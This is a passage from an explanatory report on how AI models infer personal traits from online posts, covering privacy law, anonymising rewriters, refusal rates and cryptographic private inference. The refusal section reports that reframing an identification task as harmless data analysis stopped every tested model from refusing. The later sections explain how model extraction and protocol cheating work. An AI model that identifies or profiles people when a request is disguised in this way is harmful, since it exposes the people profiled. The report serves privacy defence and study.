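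Article 22 is her biggest problem. No human considered the 180 rejected applicants, and the GDPR lists online recruitment without human involvement as an example of what it restricts. She could ask for explicit consent, but people who need a job can't easily refuse. If she instead read every application and used the scores only as a minor factor, Article 22 would probably not apply, but the other duties still would.

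From December 2027, her use of the LLM would also be high-risk under the AI Act. It could still be high-risk if she read the applications herself, because hiring tools can be high-risk if they materially influence a human's decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). Her company might also take on the duties of the system's provider, since it would be using a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk purpose that its developer may not have intended.

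In California, applicants can already ask for their scores if her company is large enough. From January 2027, the company must also warn them about the automated screening and explain it on request. It might be able to avoid offering an opt-out by claiming that the scores measure ability to do the job, but it would then need evidence that they do.

Illinois's biometric law doesn't apply to written posts. But if an employer also uses software to scan the faces in profile pictures, 200 applicants could claim a total of $200,000 for negligence, or $1 million if the employer acted recklessly. Since January 2026, Illinois has also required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring, and it bans uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect.

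In a state without such laws, the recruiter could do all of this without telling anyone, as long as she didn't discriminate illegally. If she bought the scores from a company instead, the Fair Credit Reporting Act might apply. Oddly, an applicant may therefore have more rights over a score from a specialist company than over one the recruiter generated with her own prompt.

### A right to reasonable inferences

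In all these places, a recruiter who follows the procedures can still use a bad inference. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford proposed a remedy in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), arguing that European law gives people much less control over what companies conclude about them than over the data they hand over.

Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences, which invade someone's privacy, damage their reputation, or are hard to verify and used in important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for it, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

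The recruiter would struggle with all three. The applicants wrote their posts for friends, not employers. Extraversion has little to do with warehouse work. Conscientiousness is more relevant, but by the calculation in the previous section, the LLM's scores would barely predict job performance.

One objection to a new right is that it would duplicate existing ones, since the GDPR already requires fairness and accuracy. This objection has grown stronger since 2019, because the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings gave people more power over scores. But those rulings concern who is responsible and what they must explain. A company could satisfy the duty to explain by stating clearly that it rejected someone for using too many exclamation marks. The GDPR's general fairness principle might forbid such a rejection, but it doesn't specify what evidence a company needs before using a score.

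Others worry about who decides what is reasonable. The company would write the first justification and has an incentive to find its own methods acceptable, while regulators may lack the staff to check thousands of justifications. Wachter and Mittelstadt also recognise that companies would invoke trade secrets. In the United States, such a law might conflict with freedom of speech. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescription records for marketing, and companies could argue that their conclusions about people are speech too.

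The requirement of statistical reliability could also protect people less than it seems to. If regulators accepted better-than-chance results across a large group as proof, a company whose program had IBM's correlation of 0.33 could meet the standard and still be wrong about two applicants in five. Regulators would have to ask how often the program is wrong about individuals, and how much error is acceptable when someone may lose a job.

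## Can people keep their traits from being inferred?

Most of the rights in the previous section help people only after someone has profiled them, and only if they find out. People can also try to hide clues to their traits before they post. This partly works, but most writers can't tell which words reveal their traits, and software that removes more of these clues also removes more of what the writer wanted to say.

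### Spotting the clues yourself

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults four short comments each from SynthPAI, the collection of artificial Reddit-style comments described earlier. Each comment revealed one fact about its writer, such as age or occupation. Participants rated how likely an LLM was to infer each of eight facts on a five-point scale.

A rating of "likely" or "very likely" for the right fact counted as spotting it. Participants did this 48% of the time, compared with 40% for someone choosing at random. Only 8% of participants spotted the fact in all four comments, while 14% missed all four. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. The researchers found no link between these scores and people's age, education or use of chatbots.

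Participants then learned which fact the comment revealed and tried to rewrite the comment so that an LLM could no longer infer it. This was easier than it would be in real life, where nobody tells the writer what to hide.

| Who rewrote the comment | Rewrites that hid the fact |
|---|---|
| Participants | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Rescriber, using placeholders such as "[NAME1]" | 24% |
| Rescriber, using vaguer words | 12% |

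Rescriber, a tool that finds personal information in prompts, detected some in only 78% of the comments, and its percentages exclude the other 22%. The comparison is a little unfair to Rescriber because its developers designed it to remove explicit details, not to prevent inference.

One comment mentioned that people respected the writer more for "driving them around", which suggested the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed most of the sentence but still mentioned giving people rides, so the clue remained. ChatGPT removed the mention of driving. ChatGPT did worse on a comment about a ghost in the Residenz, a palace in Munich. It replaced the name with "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the LLM could still infer the city. A participant changed the palace to a "local ghost story spot" and the monarch to a man, which hid the city.

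Wang and colleagues also sorted 124 of the participants' rewrites by strategy. Paraphrasing was the most common and the least effective, hiding the fact in 27 of 74 cases. Deleting the revealing words worked in 26 of 41, replacing a detail with something more general in 16 of 24, and making the text ambiguous in 10 of 14. The researchers had aimed for equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful rewrites, so these shares exaggerate how often each strategy works and are useful only for comparing the strategies.

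### Why deleting names and places isn't enough

Commercial anonymisers search for and mask names, places, dates and similar details in a text. In their 2023 Reddit study, Staab and colleagues ran one of Microsoft's tools on the comments before giving them to GPT-4. The tool put an asterisk in place of every location, person, organisation, event, date, age, number and currency it detected, including words such as "husband". GPT-4 still inferred location with about 55% accuracy, down from about 86%.

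The tool can't mask a place that the text never names. "Hook turn", for example, still points to Melbourne. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who walked over to see the "left shark" live after their final exams. The nickname comes from the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there.

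The 2023 study shows that masking works much less well when the clue is indirect. The table covers the five attributes the tool could handle, sorted by how hard the researchers found them to label.

| Difficulty for a human reader | GPT-4's accuracy on the original text | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
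| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Masking helped most with the nearly explicit statements at level 1. It also helped at level 4, where the clue was often a name that could be looked up, such as that of a local event. Judging by the percentages, level 5 had only 13 labels, so the drop there comes from a single answer.

### One model guesses, another rewrites

An LLM can find indirect clues because it can make the same inferences as the model that a profiler would use. In their 2024 paper, Staab and colleagues used this to build an anonymiser with two roles:

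1. A guesser LLM reads the text, estimates the writer's traits and explains which words led to each estimate.
2. A rewriter LLM receives the text and these explanations, and removes or generalises the revealing words.
3. The guesser reads the new version, without seeing the old one, and tries again.
4. The loop ends when the guesser can no longer infer anything, or after a set number of rounds.

Suppose the text is the complaint about getting stuck at a nasty intersection while "waiting for a hook turn". The guesser outputs "Melbourne" and cites the hook turn, so the rewriter changes the phrase to "waiting to turn". In the second round, the guesser might infer from "intersection" that the writer is American or Australian, because British people usually say "junction". The rewriter then replaces "intersection" with "spot".

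Without the guesser's explanations, GPT-4 hid less personal information in five rounds of rewriting than the full loop did in two.

The researchers tested the loop on 426 Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 as the final attacker. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original comments and 66.3% after Microsoft's tool had masked them. The loop reduced its accuracy to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. The loop was much better at hiding cities than countries. After three rounds, GPT-4 still named the right country 46.1% of the time. It named the right city only 1.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% after masking. This is useful because knowing someone's country leaves far more possible people than knowing their city.

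Fifty people also rated texts from both methods. Most raters considered 93% of the rewritten texts usable in an online conversation, compared with 37% of the masked ones, which were full of asterisks. Each round cost less than $0.035 per comment.

Some of the remaining inferences come from the comment's topic. If someone writes about which shade of lipstick they like, the attacker will still guess that the writer is a woman, even after the rewriter removes every mention of their sex. To prevent that guess, the rewriter would have to remove the lipstick, which would leave nothing of the comment.

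### How much meaning survives

Someone who uses a company's LLM to hide private details first has to send those details to the company. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, avoid this with a small model that runs on the user's own device. (The next section describes a cryptographic way to keep a text secret from a company that analyses it.)

GRASP uses the same small model to guess traits, rewrite texts and judge the results. During training, the model writes eight versions of each text and gives each a score:

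privacy = 0.7 × (1 − share of traits still guessed) + 0.3 × (1 − average confidence of those guesses)

score = 0.9 × privacy + 0.1 × quality

Training then makes the model more likely to produce versions that score above the average of the eight. Suppose a text reveals two traits. One version has a quality of 0.9 but leaves one trait exposed, with a confidence of 0.8. Its privacy is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41, so its score is 0.369 + 0.09 = 0.459. Another version has a quality of only 0.6 but hides both traits, so it scores 0.9 + 0.06 = 0.96. With these weights, the model learns to accept a large loss of quality for a small gain in privacy.

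Without further rules, it deleted nearly all of the text, because an almost empty text reveals nothing. The researchers therefore gave any version a score of −1 if its quality was below 0.55 or if it was less than half or more than twice as long as the original.

GRASP was tested on 723 SynthPAI comments. Another LLM, GLM-5, tried to infer the writers' traits and judged how much of the original meaning remained.

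| Version of the comments | Traits inferred correctly | Meaning kept (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 1.00 |
| Masked by Microsoft's tool | 61.0% | 0.94 |
| Two-role loop with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.61 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.42 |

The most private version reads smoothly but has lost more than half of the meaning, at least by GLM-5's scoring. On 500 harder texts, GRASP reduced accuracy from 78.1% to 33.2% but kept only 36% of the meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so the loop would probably do better with one of the strongest models of late 2026. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh warn users not to treat GRASP's output as a guarantee of anonymity.

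One way to keep more meaning is to leave in the details the writer wants to share. Someone who asks for advice about a pregnancy has to mention it, but doesn't have to name their school. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to first work out what a text is for, such as asking for help or expressing a feeling. The LLM then collects the clues to each trait, decides how much of the trait the text needs to reveal, and rewrites only the clues that reveal more than that.

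On Reddit-style texts, this reduced correct inferences from 65.0% to 35.3%, about the same as the two-role loop's 36.5%. It also kept more of the text, with a utility score of 0.92 compared with 0.79, although this score partly rewards reusing the original words. On SynthPAI, however, the two-role loop protected people better, with 33.4% correct inferences compared with 41.0%. Results on the Reddit-style texts also varied greatly by trait, with accuracy falling from 59% to 10% for location, from 89% to 73% for gender, and not at all for income.

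In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the rewriting more precise by giving the rewriter a list of the words that had most influenced an open model's estimate. With GPT-3.5 as the rewriter, this reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to 28%, compared with 39% for the ordinary loop. With GPT-4o as the rewriter, the two methods did about equally well on the same texts (27% and 26%), though the word list still helped on SynthPAI. A stronger rewriter may therefore need less help finding the clues.

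Yan and colleagues also add a short string to a post that makes certain open models refuse to profile the writer. Together, the string and the rewriting brought accuracy below 5%. But they need access to a model's internals to find such a string, and someone who notices it in a post could delete it.

All these tests cover facts such as age, gender, location and income, not the Big Five personality traits, so they don't show whether rewriting hides personality. Personality may be harder to hide, because no single term reveals that a writer is an introvert the way "hook turn" reveals that a writer lives in Melbourne.

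### Finding the few posts that leak

GraphProfiler usually traces an inference to about 3% of a person's comments, so it can suggest a small number to delete. People might do this, though few would rewrite ten years of posts.

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of deleting those comments on 30 Reddit users whose traits GraphProfiler had inferred correctly. They deleted the cited comments, rebuilt each person's network of facts and ran the program again. It was then right in 73% of cases, down from 100%. When they instead deleted the same number of randomly chosen comments, it was right in 88%.

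Removing a random 3% of someone's comments should hardly matter, so some of that drop to 88% is probably because the program gives slightly different answers each time it runs. The benefit of choosing the right comments is then nearer to 15 percentage points than 27. This gain is modest, but the user loses very little, since the remaining comments had nearly the same overall meaning as the full history.

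Deletion works better if people repeat it. After the first round, the program can look for the next-best evidence, which the user can then rewrite or delete too. Khan and colleagues don't consider this a complete defence, because long histories contain many substitute clues. Even if the program finds no more evidence, another program might.

### Changing the pixels of a photo

Hiding part of a photo has the same weakness as masking words, because the rest of the scene can still contain clues. In *Who Can See Through You?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead make tiny changes across the whole picture that mislead a VLM but are hard for people to see.

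Each colour value in a digital photo is a number from 0 to 255. The method changes no value by more than 6, so a value of 100 stays between 94 and 106. It starts with a list of private questions about the picture, such as what the person earns, and a list of ordinary ones about what it shows. It then calculates a penalty that rises when the VLM answers a private question or refuses an ordinary one, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. For each colour value, it works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the penalty, and applies the rule:

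new value = old value − 0.5 × sign(change in penalty)

The method changes the value by 0.5 in whichever direction would lower the penalty, and repeats this up to 1,200 times. The researchers tried it on 522 photos and three older open models.

| Model | Private questions answered, original photo | Private questions answered, changed photo | Ordinary questions answered, changed photo |
|---|---|---|---|
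| BLIP2 | 77% | 24% | 91% |
| InstructBLIP | 94% | 14% | 95% |
| Otter | 93% | 25% | 89% |

By comparison, masking the sensitive parts of the photos still left the models answering 61% to 70% of the private questions.

These figures count how often a model answered, not how often it was right, because the photos came without records of anyone's actual income or health. The protection was also weaker for private questions that the method hadn't used when changing the photo, with InstructBLIP answering 32% of those and Otter 36%.

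A more serious problem is that the changes mostly failed against models other than the one they were made for. People who post a photo don't know which VLM a stranger will use on it, and they can't calculate the changes for the strongest VLMs because those models are closed. The study's main experiments don't include any recent commercial model.

They also don't test compression. Social media sites often resize photos and save them in a format that discards fine detail, and the protection may depend on that detail. Until someone tests this, there is little reason to rely on the method for a real profile picture.

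### How often models refuse

AI companies could protect everyone at once by training their models not to profile people, but in 2023 they had hardly begun. When Staab and colleagues asked models to infer traits of Reddit users, Meta's and OpenAI's models refused none of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals concerned comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, so another safety filter may have caused them.

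In later tests, refusal rates varied widely between companies. When Sun and colleagues tested vision-language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 often refused to pick out private information in pictures, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at most about 2.5% of such requests in any category. The tests of IcebergExplorer showed a similar gap between GPT-4o and Gemini.

Whether an AI model refuses to identify someone can depend more on the wording of the request than on its purpose. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents had to link anonymous data to a real person. When the request stated this aim openly, Claude 4.5 almost never refused. GPT-5 refused about 5% of the time in some conditions and 25% in one, where its success rate fell from 90% to 65%. When the researchers presented the same kind of task as harmless data analysis, no model refused.

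Whether a model agrees to name a text's author can depend on how people access the model. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (November 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 declined far more often through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than through the interface that developers use to connect their own software. When it declined to name the author of a Reddit comment, it rarely gave privacy as the reason.

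These 2026 studies measure whether a model will name someone, which is a more obvious threat than estimating their age. Models probably refuse less often when asked to estimate age, gender or personality, but no recent study appears to have measured this for the leading models.

A strict ban would also have drawbacks. The two-role anonymiser works only if a model will guess the writer's traits, so a model that always refused could no longer help people find the clues in their own writing. A ban would not stop people who use open models either, because they can retrain them to stop refusing.

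### Old posts, other people and newer models

People who start being careful about what they write have usually already left years of careless posts online. Deleting those posts from a website doesn't delete copies stored elsewhere. The 2023 Reddit study used comments from 2012 to early 2016, taken from a public archive. Anyone can download a version of that archive, and it may still include comments by someone who removed their account in 2017.

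Other people can reveal a person's traits too. A friend may post a birthday photo with the person's age on the cake, and a colleague may mention their night shifts. The experiments on recipient profiling showed that messages sent to a person can also contain clues about them. None of the tools in this section can edit what other people have posted.

A defence that works against one model may fail against another. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh trained a version of GRASP that was penalised only when its guesser inferred a trait correctly. It learned to keep a revealing detail and reword it just enough to mislead that guesser. GLM-5, a stronger model, still inferred 43% of the traits in the harder texts, compared with 38% when the normal version had rewritten them. The researchers solved this by penalising every confident guess, right or wrong, so that GRASP had to delete the detail.

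Deleting a clue is therefore safer than disguising it. But an anonymiser can delete only the clues its inference model detects, and a model released two years later may detect more. Staab and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found that better models also make better anonymisers. This helps people protect texts they haven't posted yet, but a profiler can use the same models on everything they have already posted.

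## Can a profile be computed while the user's data and the model both stay secret?

Cryptography lets a user and a company compute a profile together without the user handing over the text or the company handing over the model. Rewriting a post, by contrast, hides clues from everyone who reads it, including the friends it was meant for. The cryptographic approach works well for simple models, but it is still extremely slow for large language models.

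### Why both sides want secrecy

To get a profile from a service like IBM's, the night-shift worker would have to send the company their posts, which it could then keep, lose in a breach or use for other purposes. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Inference for Rich User Data on The Cloud* (Osia, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a face photo sent for a gender estimate. The company could also run face recognition on the photo and identify the person.

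The company could avoid seeing the user's data by sending its model to the user's device, but the model may be its main asset. The company may have paid for thousands of questionnaires to train it, and a user with a copy has no reason to keep paying for results. A job applicant who knew the model's weights could also add long words to a cover letter until the openness score rose.

An exposed model can also leak facts about the people whose data trained it. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Models are often more confident about examples they were trained on, so unusually high confidence about someone's posts suggests that those posts were in the training data. If all the training data came from patients at one clinic, an attacker who finds that a person's data was included also learns that the person was a patient there.

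In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs what the training data looked like. With a face recognition model, the attacker can start from a random image and repeatedly change its pixels to make the model more confident that it shows a particular person. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this with a model trained on photos of 40 people. An earlier attack had needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one recognisable face, or about 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues first used 41,216 queries to build a close copy of the model, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy.

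The risk of revealing training data depends on the model. A face recognition model has a separate output for each person, while a gender classifier has only two outputs for thousands of people, so inverting the classifier would probably produce something like an average face. A linear model with 43 weights, trained on 2,467 essays, can store little about any one student. Some models store training examples directly, and Tramèr and colleagues recovered recognisable images of handwritten digits from one such model.

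### The case against secret models

Keeping a model secret also makes its flaws harder to examine. Outsiders can still test it by sending it inputs, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with gender classifiers, but they can't see why it makes mistakes. The EU's highest court has ruled that a company can't refuse to explain a decision just because its model is a trade secret, but the right to an explanation helps only people who know about the decision.

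Encryption makes auditing harder still. Dong, Weng and colleagues note in *Fusion* that a company could use a low-quality model without the user being able to tell. It could also pass an audit with one model and use a cheaper one the next day. If only the user receives the result, even an honest company can't check whether its model makes more mistakes about women or older people, because it sees neither the inputs nor the results.

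Cryptographers have a partial remedy, in which a company commits to one model by publishing a kind of seal that would no longer match if the weights changed. The company can then prove that the sealed model reaches a certain accuracy on test data, without revealing the weights. Such a proof is only as good as the test data. If the test is based on strangers' impressions, a model that has learned to copy those impressions could pass it.

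### Splitting a number in two

Secure multi-party computation is a group of cryptographic methods that let parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. VirtualIdentity, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2016 and described in more detail in 2018, applies these methods to profiling, with the user's device and the company's server as the two parties.

The device converts the text and photo into features, so neither leaves the device. The remaining step is to apply the linear rule from earlier sections, using the features held by the device and the weights and threshold held by the server.

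All the calculations use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 64, the number after 63 is 0, so 69 becomes 5 and −6 becomes 58. A real system uses a much larger modulus, so that sums don't wrap around by accident.

To split the number 5 between itself and the server, the device picks a random number from 0 to 63, say 50, and keeps it. It sends the server 19, because 50 + 19 = 69, which is 5 modulo 64. The server learns nothing about the 5 from this number, since every number from 0 to 63 was equally likely to be sent, whatever the secret was. The two parts are called shares, and the technique is called secret sharing.

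To add secret numbers, each side adds its own shares. Multiplying them is harder because the result also depends on products of one side's share and the other's, which neither side can compute alone. VirtualIdentity solves this with a method Donald Beaver published in 1991.

### One multiplication, step by step

Beaver's method needs random numbers prepared in advance. In VirtualIdentity, a third party called the trusted initialiser supplies them and then takes no further part. It picks two random numbers, *u* and *v*, and multiplies them to get *w*. It splits each of the three into two shares, one for the device and one for the server, so neither side knows *u*, *v* or *w*.

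Suppose the night-shift post has *x* = 5 long words, and an invented model for openness gives long words a weight of *y* = 3. The initialiser has picked *u* = 11 and *v* = 20, so *w* = 220, which is 28 modulo 64.

| Number | Value | Device's share | Server's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*, long words in the post | 5 | 50 | 19 |
| *y*, weight for long words | 3 | 40 | 27 |
| *u*, random | 11 | 30 | 45 |
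| *v*, random | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| *w* = *uv* | 28 | 60 | 32 |

1. Each side subtracts its share of *u* from its share of *x*, and its share of *v* from its share of *y*. The device gets 20 and 33, and the server gets 38 and 14.
2. They send each other these results and add them up. Both now know that *d* = *x* − *u* = 58 and *e* = *y* − *v* = 47, which are the same as −6 and −17 modulo 64.
3. Each side adds its share of *w*, *d* times its share of *v*, and *e* times its share of *u*. The device also adds *de*. The device ends up with 58 and the server with 21.

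These two numbers are shares of the product, since 58 + 21 = 79, which is 15 modulo 64. The method works because *x* is *u* + *d* and *y* is *v* + *e*:

*xy* = (*u* + *d*)(*v* + *e*) = *w* + *dv* + *eu* + *de*

With the numbers above, this is 28 − 120 − 187 + 102 = −177, and adding 64 three times gives 15.

Knowing that *d* is 58 doesn't help the server. A post with nine long words would also give 58 if the initialiser had picked *u* = 15, which was just as likely as 11. But each random number is safe to use only once. If the device used *u* = 11 again for a feature with value 9, *d* would be 62, and the server could tell that this feature was 4 larger than the other one.

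The device and server keep their shares of the product separate for now, because a user who knew that 5 × *y* = 15 could work out the weight. They then multiply the other features in the same way.

### From a sum to a yes or no

Suppose the openness model also subtracts 1 for each exclamation mark and has a threshold of 10. The post has two exclamation marks, so its sum is 15 − 2 = 13. The device and server each have a share of the sum and need to find out whether it is at least 10, without either learning the sum itself.

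They first convert the shares into shares of the sum's binary digits, or bits. This works like adding two numbers by hand, except that they calculate each carry with secure multiplications, this time modulo 2. They can then compare the sum with the threshold bit by bit.

| | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Threshold, 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The highest bit where two numbers differ decides which is larger. Here it is the 4s, where the sum has a 1, so the sum is larger. The device and server can't simply look for this bit, because that would reveal part of the sum. For every position, they instead multiply two secret values:

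- a value that is 1 only if the threshold has a 1 there and the sum has a 0
- a value that is 1 only if all the higher bits are equal

In the 2s position, the first value is 1, but the second is 0 because the 4s differ, so the product is 0, as it is in every other position. If the sum had been below the threshold, exactly one product would have been 1. The device and server add up their shares of the products and reveal only the final answer, here "open", to the user.

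Converting to bits is a large part of the work. For a modulus of 2⁶⁴, Wang and colleagues' formula gives 960 secure multiplications of single bits, in eight rounds of messages. The protocol also handles only whole numbers, so a weight such as 0.237 must first be multiplied by, say, 1,000, and anything beyond that precision is lost.

To estimate age, VirtualIdentity runs all three of its models at once. It first reveals whether the person is under 35, then reveals only the answer from the model for that age group.

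### A well-protected guess

Wang and colleagues tested the system with a computer in Tacoma and a server at the University of Washington. A profile took 14 to 16 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds without protection. That wait would matter little to someone who wants one profile.

The resulting profile would often be wrong. The models' accuracies were 74% for gender, 51% to 58% for personality, and 55% to 62% for the three age models, against baselines of about 50%. Finding the right one of four age brackets takes two correct answers in a row, so the system would succeed only about a third of the time if the errors are independent, compared with a quarter for guessing.

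These results come from ordinary tests of the models, and cryptography can't make them more accurate. Rounding the weights could make them slightly worse.

### Copying a model through its answers

A user who never sees a model's weights can still work them out from enough of its answers, which is called model extraction. Suppose VirtualIdentity returned the score instead of a yes or no. The user could first send a list of 43 zeros, and the score would be minus the threshold. The user could then change only the feature for long words to 1, and the score would rise by exactly the weight for long words. Repeating this for every feature would reveal all 43 weights and the threshold in 44 queries, which would take less than 12 minutes at 16 seconds per query. The same 44 queries would expose all five personality models, because they use the same features.

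Many services return a probability, *p*, which is nearly as revealing. For logistic regression, the attacker can turn it back into a score:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ⟨**x**, **a**⟩ − *b*

Tramèr and colleagues tested such attacks on services from Amazon and BigML, using models they had trained in their own accounts. They used 650 queries to copy an Amazon model that recognises handwritten digits. The attack took 70 seconds and cost seven cents, and the copy gave the same answer as the original on every input they tested.

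VirtualIdentity returns only labels, which makes extracting the model slower but doesn't prevent it. An attacker can take two inputs that get different labels, try the point halfway between them and keep halving the gap until they find where the label changes. In tests on several linear models, extracting a model this way took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as when the service returned probabilities. This suggests that extracting one VirtualIdentity personality model would take about 2,200 queries, or ten hours. Another method needed 827 queries on average to build a copy that agreed with the original more than 99% of the time.

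Encryption also makes this attack harder to detect. An ordinary service could detect that someone keeps sending texts with no words and one exclamation mark, but VirtualIdentity's server can't read the features it receives because they are encrypted. The server can limit how many profiles each user gets, though an attacker could open more accounts.

### Cheating and collusion

So far, the attacker has followed the protocol and only chosen strange inputs. VirtualIdentity assumes that both sides are "honest but curious": they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Users have little reason to follow it, because they control their own devices and can change the software.

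In the openness example, a cheating user could subtract 3 from their share of the sum just before the comparison. The sum would then be 10, and the answer would still be "open". If they subtracted 4 in another run, the answer would change. They would then know that the true score is exactly 3 above the threshold, which the system was supposed to hide. A cheating user can therefore learn an exact score with a few extra runs, and can work out the model from 44 such scores.

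*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general attack on many secure computation systems for neural networks. A cheating user could learn the model's weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that relied only on the model's answers. The paper also presents a system that resists the attack. Once the preparation is done, this system takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as a similar one that trusts the user, which seems a reasonable slowdown. But most researchers still assume that everyone follows the protocol. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems for language models and similar networks, and 55 of them made this assumption.

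The trusted initialiser is another weak point. If it told the server that *u* was 11, the server could add this to *d* and get 58 + 11 = 69, which modulo 64 is 5, the user's number of long words. If it told the user that *v* was 20, the user could calculate 47 + 20 = 67, which modulo 64 is 3, the model's weight. Both secrets stay safe only if the initialiser helps neither side. The device and server can generate the random numbers together instead, but this takes much more computation.

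Users also have to trust the program on their own device, because it reads the original text and photo. If the company wrote the program, it could send both to the server. Someone would have to inspect the code to rule this out, and most users can't.

### Whoever gets the answer has the profile

VirtualIdentity shows the result only to the user. This suits someone curious about what their posts reveal, but most companies want profiles for themselves. It would be easy to change the last step so that the device sends its share of the answer to the server.

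The company would then never see the worker's night-shift post, including the complaint about the vending machine, but it would still have the profile a recruiter wants, "27 to 34, female, high openness, low extraversion". It could use this profile to choose advertisements, set prices or reject a job application, just as if it had read the post. Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, this would still be a breach of privacy.

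A company could get some of the benefit without the profile, for example by sending several advertisements to the device, which would choose one to display. But if the worker clicked on an advertisement meant only for introverts, the company could still guess that the worker is an introvert.

Secure computation also needs the user to take part. It can't protect a stranger whose public posts a recruiter copies into a chatbot, because the recruiter already has the text.

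### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. The user encrypts the features and sends them to the server. The server adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers and sends back an encrypted result, which only the user can decrypt. Unlike in secret sharing, the two sides don't have to exchange messages during the calculation.

Working with encrypted data takes a lot of computation. Each encrypted number takes up far more space than the original and allows only a limited number of multiplications before the server has to refresh it with a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

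Many homomorphic schemes also support only addition and multiplication. Language models need other functions, such as exponentials and square roots, so the server approximates them. For example, 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 uses only addition and multiplication and is close to e^*x* when *x* is small. It gives 1.625 at *x* = 0.5, where the true value is 1.649, but 8.5 at *x* = 3, where the true value is 20.1. Larger numbers therefore need longer formulas with more multiplications. Language models produce a few very large numbers internally, which makes the approximation harder.

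Even the fastest recent results are still slow. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the eight-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 on an encrypted input of 128 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 100 words of English. One pass through the model took 366 seconds on a single NVIDIA H100, a powerful AI chip, compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier method on the same hardware.

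This system protects the user's text but doesn't aim to protect the model. Llama's weights are already public, and the user's device needs part of the model to prepare the input. A company that wants to keep its model secret would need additional protection.

### What secrecy costs for a language model

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the model. Das and colleagues collected published times per token for four systems and estimated how long larger models would take with the same methods.

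| Method | 7 to 13 billion weights, measured | 70 billion, estimated | 405 billion, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties, with random data prepared by a third (SIGMA) | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Secret sharing among three parties (PUMA) | 3 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Secret sharing and homomorphic encryption combined (BumbleBee) | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
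| Homomorphic encryption alone (NEXUS), one text at a time | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

Without protection, a model with 70 billion weights takes a few hundredths of a second per token. A short profile such as "27 to 34, female, high openness, low extraversion" might take about 15 tokens. Generating it would take about 40 minutes at PUMA's speed for a small model and about three and a half hours at BumbleBee's, not counting the time to read the posts.

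The rows aren't directly comparable, because the systems use different hardware and protect against different things. SIGMA looks fastest partly because its time excludes preparation. Like VirtualIdentity, it relies on random data from a third party, but it needs 255 to 419 gigabytes of it for each query, even with the small models. NEXUS is much faster per text when it processes 32 texts at once, taking 52 seconds per token. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems had published results that could be compared fairly.

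*LLM-Redactor*, an April 2026 comparison of privacy techniques, reports that homomorphic encryption is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary processing for full language models. According to Das and colleagues, the largest model that researchers have run with standard cryptographic protection has 13 billion weights, a record that has stood since 2024. The largest public models have more than a trillion.

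A linear model runs much faster on secret data because it doesn't need a language model's more complicated functions, which are trivial on an ordinary chip but take many rounds of messages when the numbers are secret. A company could probably avoid most of this delay by running a public embedding model on the user's device and protecting only its own linear model. The embedding might have a thousand numbers instead of 43 features, but the extra multiplications would add little time. This would allow better predictions than VirtualIdentity's, though they would still be limited by how much posts reveal about personality, which cryptography can't change.

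### Running the model on the user's device

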